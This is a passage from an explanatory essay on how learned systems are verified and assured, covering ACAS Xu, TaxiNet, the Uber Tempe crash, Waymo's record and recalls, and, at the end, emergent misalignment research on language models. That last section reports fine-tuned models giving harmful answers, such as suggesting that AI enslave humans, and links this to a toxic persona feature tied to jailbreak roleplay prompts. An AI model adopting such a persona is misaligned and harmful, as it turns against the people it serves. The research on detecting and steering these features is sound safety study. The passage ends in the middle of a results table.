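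Random simulation rarely finds such cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, it took about 14 batches of that size to find one collision. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, the fastest aircraft to collide was flying at 452 ft/s, while the backward search found a collision at 882 ft/s.

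Bak and Tran also proved that, under their assumptions, the version with rounded inputs avoids every collision if the aircraft flies in a narrower speed range of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million starting cases. It does not extend to the original networks, which receive unrounded inputs, or to speeds outside that range, and an aircraft at 964 ft/s could still collide.

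These failures may come from poor advice in the table itself rather than from errors in how the neural networks copied it. The table's designers minimised an average penalty and did not require that every collision be avoided, so even a network that reproduced the table perfectly could fail a requirement that the table doesn't meet.

A proof that includes the motion of the aircraft also holds only where the motion model is accurate. The model here leaves out delays, sensor errors and intruders that turn. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a proved property of a model is useful in practice only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system and to assumptions about the system's surroundings.

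### Rounding errors in a proof

Even a proof about the network alone may not hold on an aircraft's computer because of rounding. Reluplex treats the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer rounds every number to a fixed number of digits. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. Subtracting first gives 1. The same network can therefore return slightly different scores on two computers that add the same numbers in a different order.

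Reluplex also rounds its calculations, so Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 of the algorithm's main steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this increases confidence in a proof but does not guarantee that it is correct.

Such errors can matter in practice. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took a network that a verification program had certified as robust and efficiently found inputs that proved the program wrong. They also built networks specifically to make another verification program give wrong answers. Their results show that a verification program has to account for rounding before anyone can treat its output as a guarantee, though they don't show that the ACAS Xu proofs are wrong. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that existing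 programs set limits on the full-precision network when they should set them on the network as deployed.

The 2026 competition changed its rules to deal with part of this problem. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that broke the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so one program could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Now the input must meet the constraints exactly. If the output meets them only to within 0.0001, the program still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a program that reports a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

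The search by Bak and Tran largely avoids the problem within the network, because it runs the network instead of reasoning about its equations. This works only because ACAS Xu has few inputs. Five inputs with 100 possible values each would give 10 billion combinations, while a network that takes a small colour image of 360 by 200 pixels has 216,000 inputs.

### TaxiNet and the set of runway images

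TaxiNet, a research system from Boeing, steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre line of a runway. A neural network uses an image from an onboard camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer.

An engineer might require the network's estimate to be within 1 m of the truth whenever the aircraft is 3 m left of the line. But the aircraft's position is not an input to the network, so to prove the requirement, the engineer would need to describe every image the camera could take from that position, in any light, with any shadows, tyre marks or rain. For ACAS Xu, "1,500 to 1,800 feet away" is a condition on one input, but no equation defines which pixel values show a runway from 3 m left of the line. The National Academies describe the same obstacle for cars, where it is unclear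 how to specify that an image contains a car.

Verification programs can prove more limited statements about images. In one benchmark from the 2026 competition, they must determine whether a network gives the same label to an indoor object when the camera moves by up to about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by up to about 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark uses networks that developers trained to be easy to verify. One of these networks labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, the competition's winning program could prove that the label would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255, less than 1% of the brightness range. Neither kind of proof covers changes such as a long shadow across a runway.

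Researchers can also use a second network in place of the missing equation. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that joins a network for recognising handwritten digits to a generator network that produces slanted versions of each digit. The verification program then checks every image the generator can produce from a stated range of inputs. Researchers at Stanford applied this idea to TaxiNet in 2021, using a generator whose inputs included the aircraft's position and heading. They could then write the requirement in physical terms again, but the proof covers only images from the generator, so it excludes a wet runway at sunset if the generator never produces one.

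Simulation can expose some of the gaps. In 2020, researchers from Berkeley and Boeing ran TaxiNet in a flight simulator and found that it was sensitive to changes in lighting caused by the time of day and clouds. They retrained the network on images from the situations that caused trouble, and its steering improved. These results cover only the conditions they chose to vary, and only in simulated images.

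### A runtime monitor

Engineers can also accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and limit the consequences. A runtime monitor is a simpler, separately checked component that tracks a learned one in operation and takes over when a stated condition is violated. Zheng and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, called a Simplex architecture, in which a learned controller normally runs the system and a monitor switches to a verified safe controller when it detects unsafe behaviour.

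For a taxiing aircraft, the safe action could be to brake. A simple condition for doing so would be

|y| + s × sin |φ| ≥ d, where s = vt + v²/(2b)

Here y is the distance from the centre line, φ is the heading error, and d is the largest distance from the line that is still safe. The stopping distance s depends on the aircraft's speed v, the delay t before the brakes act, and the deceleration b. The condition assumes that the aircraft rolls straight and moves further from the line while it stops.

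Suppose the aircraft moves at 10 m/s, the delay is 0.5 s, the deceleration is 2 m/s² and the limit is 8 m from the centre line. The aircraft needs 5 + 25 = 30 m to stop. With a heading error of 5 degrees, it drifts 2.6 m sideways in that distance, so the monitor must brake once the aircraft is 5.4 m from the centre line. At 20 m/s, it needs 110 m to stop and would drift 9.6 m. A 5-degree error would then trigger the brakes even on the centre line, which is also a reason to limit the speed.

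The condition doesn't mention images, so an engineer can check it without knowing how the network works. But the monitor needs measurements of y and φ that don't come from the same network. Satellite navigation could supply the position and would not need to be as accurate as the camera. If the satellite position could be wrong by up to 3 m, the monitor would have to brake at 2.4 m instead of 5.4 m. That would cause more unnecessary stops, and stopping on a runway is a hazard if another aircraft is about to land.

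In 2020, a team led by Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace demonstrated this approach for aircraft taxiing. They built a system around a neural network, with several kinds of monitor and a switch to safer behaviour, and it kept the aircraft safe even when the network had defects. The demonstration shows that the arrangement can work against the defects the team tried, but not how often the monitors would miss others.

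The monitor's own model can also be incomplete. The braking condition ignores any turn that the network commands during the half-second delay, and it assumes a deceleration that the aircraft may not achieve on a wet surface. Some monitors instead check whether the aircraft is operating in conditions the system was designed for, such as daylight and clear weather, but these checks may also depend on learned computer vision. An aircraft in flight cannot stop as a taxiing one can, so it needs a safe controller that can keep it flying.

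### The aviation rules

Existing aviation standards call for developers to trace software from written requirements down to the code. Developers can't trace a neural network's individual parameters to requirements, because training sets all the parameters together. Regulators can't rely on test flights alone, because confirming the failure rates they require for the most critical functions would take billions of hours. They are therefore writing rules for how developers specify, train and check learned components.

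The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second version of its guidance in 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and includes these expectations:

- **Operating domain:** The developer defines the conditions in which the learned component will work, including the ranges of its inputs, and monitors whether it stays within them.
- **Data:** The developer shows that the training and test data are accurate, complete and representative of that domain.
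- **Explainability:** Engineers and accident investigators can find out why the component produced an output, and its users get the explanations they need while operating it.

In November 2025, EASA turned this approach into its first formal regulatory proposal on AI and opened it for comment until February 2026. It planned a second proposal to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

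Industry is writing a separate standard through a joint committee of SAE International, a US-based engineering society, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics. The committee began work in 2019 with members from companies, authorities and universities. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) described what a standard would need to bring machine learning into safety-critical aircraft and ground systems. The resulting standard, called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, sets out a development process in which the operating domain and the data have their own requirements, much as ordinary software does.

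The committee opened a draft for comment on 1 August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In June 2025, EUROCAE had listed 31 December 2026 as the target for publication, but August slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026. Even on the earlier schedule, manufacturers would have had the final text for only a few months by late 2026.

Once trained, the ACAS Xu networks give the same scores for the same inputs on the same computer and software, so EUROCAE's description of AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic doesn't quite fit them. Their operating domain is a short list of ranges, such as 0 to 60,760 feet for distance and 100 to 1,200 ft/s for the aircraft's speed. Their training data cover the table's whole grid, so an engineer can check the coverage directly and compare any doubtful advisory with the table.

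TaxiNet's developers can list times of day, weather and runway markings, and collect images for each combination. They can also measure the aircraft's true position to check the network's estimates. But an image that fits every listed condition may still differ from the training images in a way that affects steering.

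## Self-driving cars: miles driven in place of a physical argument

Developers of self-driving cars face TaxiNet's problem on a much larger scale, because a city street varies far more than a runway. Engineers can use physics to calculate a car's stopping distance, but not to determine whether the car will detect a person in the road and correctly predict where she is going. To assess that, developers rely heavily on how many miles their cars have driven and how often they crashed.

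### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph (20 m/s), with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's records.

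The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted the object's path from its goal and its earlier positions. The goal depended on the label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally given the goal of continuing along that lane. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. It gave "other" objects no goal, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

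The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
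| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but only the software's last prediction put her in the car's path. Labeling her a pedestrian might not have fixed this immediately, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk. It could also predict a crossing from a pedestrian's speed and direction, but only if it kept the same label on that person for long enough.

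The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. By then it could not do so within its limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for the rate at which deceleration could increase, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been streaming a video on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

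Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 17 mph. But with the increase in braking limited to 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph.

### Learned labels and hand-written rules

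The changing labels were probably a failure of a learned component, since developers usually train classifiers on examples. The other faults look like decisions that people wrote into the software or made about the car:

- The software discarded an object's earlier positions when its label changed.
- It gave pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It delayed emergency braking by a second, limited its strength, and would not use it merely to soften an impact.
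- Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

This division is an inference from how developers usually build such systems, but most of Uber's repairs were to the rules. Uber made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the delay, let the car brake to soften a collision and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That software also labelled her correctly, so the simulation doesn't show how much each change contributed.

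Any classifier will sometimes be wrong, but Uber's rules made the errors much more damaging by discarding measurements that were useful whatever the object was. The woman was crossing steadily, so extending a straight line through her last few positions would probably have put her predicted path in the car's lane, however the system labeled her.

The Volvo's emergency braking could have served as a runtime monitor. Uber disabled it because the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

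The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and that Uber trained them for it. Uber therefore knew about the hazard and relied on a person to compensate for the software.

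### How many miles are enough

Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile route in Tempe about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. That was far too few miles to give a useful estimate of the cars' fatality rate.

If a car has a probability p of a fatal failure in each mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

To reject the rate p with 95% confidence, the tester must drive enough miles without a failure that the chance of doing so would be only 5% if the true rate were p. This requires pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so n ≈ 3/p. This is the 3/n rule for failure-free tests, solved for the number of miles.

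In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to American traffic, which had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The required distance is 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. Uber's 560,000 miles could have shown only that the rate was below about 540 deaths per 100 million miles, even if every trip had been self-driven and free of deaths.

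One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that a car is somewhat better than human drivers takes far more miles. Over 5 billion miles, the national rate implies about 55 deaths, and self-driving cars with a true rate 20% lower would have about 44. Chance typically moves a count of 44 up or down by √44, or 6.6, so the difference of 11 is barely large enough for 95% confidence, and a few more deaths by chance would make it too small. Kalra and Paddock calculated that some comparisons would require hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

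Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the same argument about flight-control software in 1993. The usual target for the most critical aircraft functions is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, a test would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 34 years on 10,000 computers. Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular workaround of running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure rates. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together far less often if their failures were independent, but programmers can make the same mistakes. Confirming independence would take as much testing as confirming the original claim.

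This arithmetic assumes that future driving resembles the test. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas, 2016), from a mailing-list discussion of the RAND figures, adds the condition that the cars must meet "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. Suppose a car fails fatally once per 1,000 miles of flooded road, and one mile in 10 million is flooded. Floods then cause one death per 10 billion miles, which a test of 275 million miles would almost certainly miss. If the company expands to a city where one mile in 10,000 is flooded, the same car causes one death per 10 million miles, about nine times the national rate of road deaths from all causes.

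The software must also stay the same, because strictly a new version has driven no miles. An update usually changes only part of the system, so most of the old evidence probably still applies, but showing how much requires an argument about what changed. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher's message from December 2025, describes work that treats miles driven as an addition to whatever confidence the developer could justify beforehand. Later refinements account for changes in the car or its use. The researcher considers this more realistic than starting from nothing, because no developer puts a car on the road without precautions. But strong claims remain hard to prove, and the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

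### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has since driven most of the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example with no one behind the wheel. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, its cars were in 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed and 82% fewer in which anyone reported an injury. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

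Waymo reports 47 fewer serious crashes than expected with human drivers. If that is a 94% reduction, human drivers would have had about 50 such crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about three. With so few crashes, the true average could plausibly be as high as nine, but that would still be a reduction of more than 80%. Chance can't explain the difference, although an inaccurate estimate for human drivers could explain some of it.

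The same distance is much weaker evidence about deaths. Even with no deaths in 220 million miles, the 95% upper confidence bound on the death rate would be 1.36 per 100 million miles, which is above the national average of 1.09. Serious crashes are a better measure because the human benchmark rate for them is roughly 20 times the death rate. Cars that avoid serious crashes probably avoid deaths too, but a rare failure could cause few crashes and still be unusually deadly.

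Waymo calculated these results itself, but it also describes a peer-reviewed analysis of its first 56.7 million miles, covering 11 types of crash. The analysis found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. A general reduction in crashes could hide a new danger to one group, but these results are good evidence that it didn't for pedestrians or cyclists.

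The comparison depends on which human driving the benchmark includes. An earlier edition of Waymo's data, covering driving up to December 2025, used human crash rates for surface streets, so Waymo could not use that comparison to show that its cars were safer on freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. A company can suspend its service in a storm, while the human average includes people who drive through it. These limits don't negate the reduction for the passengers and pedestrians involved, but they restrict how far the figure applies to other roads and weather.

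### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Despite this record, Waymo's cars behaved badly in some conditions, which led to two recalls in 2026. US law requires a company that finds a safety defect to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if the remedy is only a software update.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross but failed to respond properly, slowing down and then driving on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes the defect as slowing but not always stopping for such water on faster roads.

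Physics gives a rough idea of when water becomes dangerous. A car floats when it displaces its own weight in water. A 2,200 kg car with a floor area of 8 m² floats when the water is about 28 cm above its floor, and the tyres lose much of their grip before then. But this calculation requires the water's depth, which a camera can't measure through muddy water.

As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps on the day of the incident to exclude places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. NHTSA noted in its acknowledgement of the recall that the final remedy was still under development. Restricting where and when the cars drive is a sound response and faster than retraining, but it relies on forecasts and maps to identify floods before a car reaches them.

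The other recall concerned freeway construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one incident on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to deal with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said this may have happened because the software did not recognise the construction zone, because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

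These seven incidents in one day illustrate a problem with counting miles. Human drivers usually make different mistakes from one another, while all of Waymo's cars run much the same software. The company estimated that all 3,871 vehicles in the recall had the defect. When a condition that triggers such a defect becomes common, many cars can fail at once, so their miles are not independent trials. Shared software also makes repairs much faster. Waymo began installing an update on 16 June and had it on every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

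The update improved the recognition of construction zones, changed their priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. By November, the problem had returned in some form. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and that the company then stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, but did not yet have a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

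Waymo filed a second recall that day because cars could fail to follow an officer directing traffic. In one case, a car was obeying an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Waymo had already struggled to confirm that a repair worked. In a December 2025 recall, NHTSA (2025) described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In November 2026 the agency began investigating whether Waymo's software update had adequately fixed this. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied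 that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Waymo has no equation that predicts how a software update will affect every arrangement of cones, signs and buses. It can test the update in simulations, on closed tracks and on the road, but the arrangements it doesn't think to test are the ones most likely to cause the next recall. The crash record is also of little use for judging the June update, which didn't exist when the 220 million miles ended in March.

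### A following distance from physics

Physics can provide a better argument for the parts of driving that depend mainly on motion. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule gives the distance a car must keep from the car in front to avoid hitting it, even if that car suddenly brakes as hard as it can.

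Call the speed of the rear car v and the speed of the front car u. The rule assumes that the rear car takes a time t to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at a during that time. It travels vt + ½at² before braking and reaches a speed of v + at. It then brakes at b or harder, which takes at most another (v + at)²/(2b). Meanwhile the front car brakes at B or less, and travels at least u²/(2B) before it stops. The safe distance is the difference:

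d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph), with t = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.4 m before braking and 124.0 m while braking. The front car covers 56.3 m. The rear car therefore has to stay 83 m behind. The formula gives this distance without any crash tests, and it also works at 20 m/s or 40 m/s.

The formula shows exactly which assumptions the answer depends on, and an engineer can change them one at a time:

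| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Values above | 83 m |
| Both cars brake half as hard, as on a slippery road | 151 m |
| Only the rear car brakes half as hard | 207 m |
| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 21 m |
| The front car hits something and stops instantly | 139 m |

The rule doesn't cover the last case because it assumes that the front car can only stop by braking. A car that keeps 83 m back is not safe if the car ahead hits a stationary lorry. The rule omits this mechanism, like the wind forces at Tacoma, but anyone reading the derivation can find the omission and decide whether to allow for it.

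Choosing the values is harder than using the formula. Cautious values leave large gaps that other drivers will move into, and reduce how many cars a road can carry. At 30 m/s with cars 5 m long, a gap of 83 m allows about 1,200 cars an hour in each lane, and a gap of 151 m allows about 700. The values also have to match the current road surface. If a car uses dry-road braking values on ice, it will calculate a gap that is far too short, even though it applies the formula correctly.

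The rule also assumes that the positions and speeds of other cars, which come from the car's sensors and learned components, are correct. If the front car is travelling at 27 m/s but the software estimates 30 m/s, the rear car will keep 83 m away when it needs 94 m. An engineer can measure how large such errors usually are and add a margin for them. No margin on the distance helps if the software fails to detect the front car or places it in another lane.

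The Tempe crash shows how much this matters. If we treat the woman as a stationary obstacle in the car's lane (u = 0) and keep the other values the same, the formula gives a required distance of 68 m at 3.9 seconds before the impact. The car was then 74 m away, so it could have stopped even with fairly gentle braking. But the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, where the rule would not have applied to her. It first placed her partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the impact, when the required distance was 66 m and the car was about 28 m away.

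## Language models: an effect of fine-tuning that no theory predicted

Developers of language models, like Waymo with its software updates, can't calculate in advance how fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour in situations they haven't tested. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and usually trained further to answer questions as an assistant. Developers and their customers often fine-tune one for a particular job, such as programming. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could also make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

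### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the version published in *Nature* that January, gives the main results. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The effect also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

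The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions that the same researchers fixed in advance. In these experiments, another language model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Nadaf and Betley's team both count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that gibberish doesn't count.

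Two controls help narrow down the cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI with correct and insecure answers to the same coding requests. Only the insecure answers led to misalignment, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Betley's team kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it for a security course. The misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests that the model's behaviour depended on the intention the examples implied as well as on the code.

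The second control has not worked in every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching examples did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. The effect is weak in this model, so we can infer little about GPT-4o from this result, but a developer can't assume that an innocent explanation in the training data will prevent misalignment in a different model.

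The effect also occurs without code. Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Wrong answers in every subject produced more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong answers produced slightly more than absurd ones. Fine-tuning affected a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training in much the same way, so the effect can't come only from fine-tuning wearing away safety training.

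### A network with known equations

Unlike the designers of the Tacoma bridge, a language model's developers have all the equations. They know every parameter and every step of the arithmetic, and they can run the model to see how it answers any question, but each run tests only one question. They have no shorter calculation that predicts from the fine-tuning data how the model's answers will change on questions nobody has asked. A developer who checked the fine-tuned GPT-4o only on programming would have found the expected insecure code but no sign of the other problem.

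A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise unchanged would fit the 6,000 examples, and so would a model that gives harmful answers on every subject. Training could produce either one, depending on the network's inductive bias, which Vafa and colleagues probed with simulated orbits. There was no accepted theory of what that bias was for a large language model, or of how far a narrow change would spread.

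Researchers don't seem to have predicted the effect by intuition either. *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (Intelligibberish, 2026), a blog post about later work, reports second-hand that AI safety experts failed to predict the result in a pre-registered survey. Betley's team found the effect by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

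The blog post also describes a possible reason for the spread. General misalignment appears to fit the fine-tuning data with a lower loss (the error that training reduces) than misalignment confined to one subject. If so, ordinary training will tend to produce general misalignment first. But researchers worked this out from models that were already misaligned, and developers can't use it to predict whether a new data set will make 0.1% or 20% of answers harmful.

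### Persona features

To look for a mechanism, researchers examine a network's activations, the numbers that each layer calculates for every token of text. Each layer of Qwen2.5-14B produces 5,120 of these per token, which can be treated as a vector. Some directions in the space of these vectors correspond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues searched for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum:

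h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here h is the set of activations and b is a constant. The directions d₁, d₂, … are called features, and a₁, a₂, … are their strengths, almost all of which are zero for any one token. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on a middle layer of GPT-4o and obtained 2.1 million features. Researchers have to work out what each feature represents from the texts in which it is strongest, because nobody decides this beforehand.

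The team then compared the features in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data, using 44 questions that might bring out misaligned behaviour. They took the 1,000 features that had strengthened the most, tested how each affected the model's answers, and narrowed them to ten. The most influential, which they named the toxic persona feature, was strongest in quotations from morally questionable characters and in prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safety rules by giving it a character to play. Several others were strongest in sarcastic writing, including long passages of joke advice.

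Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training, because the text contains them. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the features of characters who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more probable. The same features influence answers on other subjects. The team found further evidence in some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. After the team rewarded them for wrong advice, these models sometimes mentioned playing a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

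### Adding and removing a feature

A feature that is strong whenever a model gives harmful answers might be only a by-product of those answers. Researchers can check with an intervention, as in the experiment on the transformer trained on oscillators. While the model is producing an answer, they replace the activations at one layer with

h′ = h + αd

where d is the feature's direction and α sets the size of the change. The parameters stay the same, and the later layers process the altered activations as usual. A positive α adds the feature and a negative α takes it away.

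Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less misaligned. Steering a model strongly enough in any direction makes its answers incoherent, so Wang and colleagues limited the steering strength α to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined features that had weakened during fine-tuning and restored them by adding a vector to the activations at every token. The vector was 0.4 times as long as a typical set of activations. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If the feature is perpendicular to the activations, adding the vector makes them about 8% longer (√(1 + 0.4²) = 1.08) and turns them by 22 degrees, which is a substantial change.

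One of these features is normally strongest at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Restoring it reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. However, many of the features that were effective when restored had little effect when OpenAI removed them from the original model, so a weakened assistant feature is unlikely to be the whole cause of the misalignment.

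Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four openly available models. In each model, they selected about 30 features whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, and about a fifth of these features produced misalignment. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, adding a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning had made at most 35% misaligned.

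In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also tested random features from among those that fine-tuning had shifted the most. At the best strength for each feature, the random features produced misaligned answers 0.06–0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the selected features. The effect therefore depends on which feature researchers add, and does not come from just any disturbance to the network.

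These experiments show that adding certain features can cause harmful answers, but not that fine-tuning causes them in the same way. A fan heater would warm the house in the thermostat example, but that doesn't mean the house was cold because it lacked one. A better test is to block the suspected mechanism during fine-tuning and see whether the misalignment still develops.

Nadaf had the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The differences in activations between the two readings gave a small set of directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data.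 The intervention may simply have prevented that learning, in which case the result would not explain how learning a narrow behaviour leads to broader misalignment.

Other researchers have intervened on smaller parts of a network, such as attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different kinds of bad advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the activations towards misalignment, and replaced the outputs of the top five with those of the original model.

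| Bad advice in training | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

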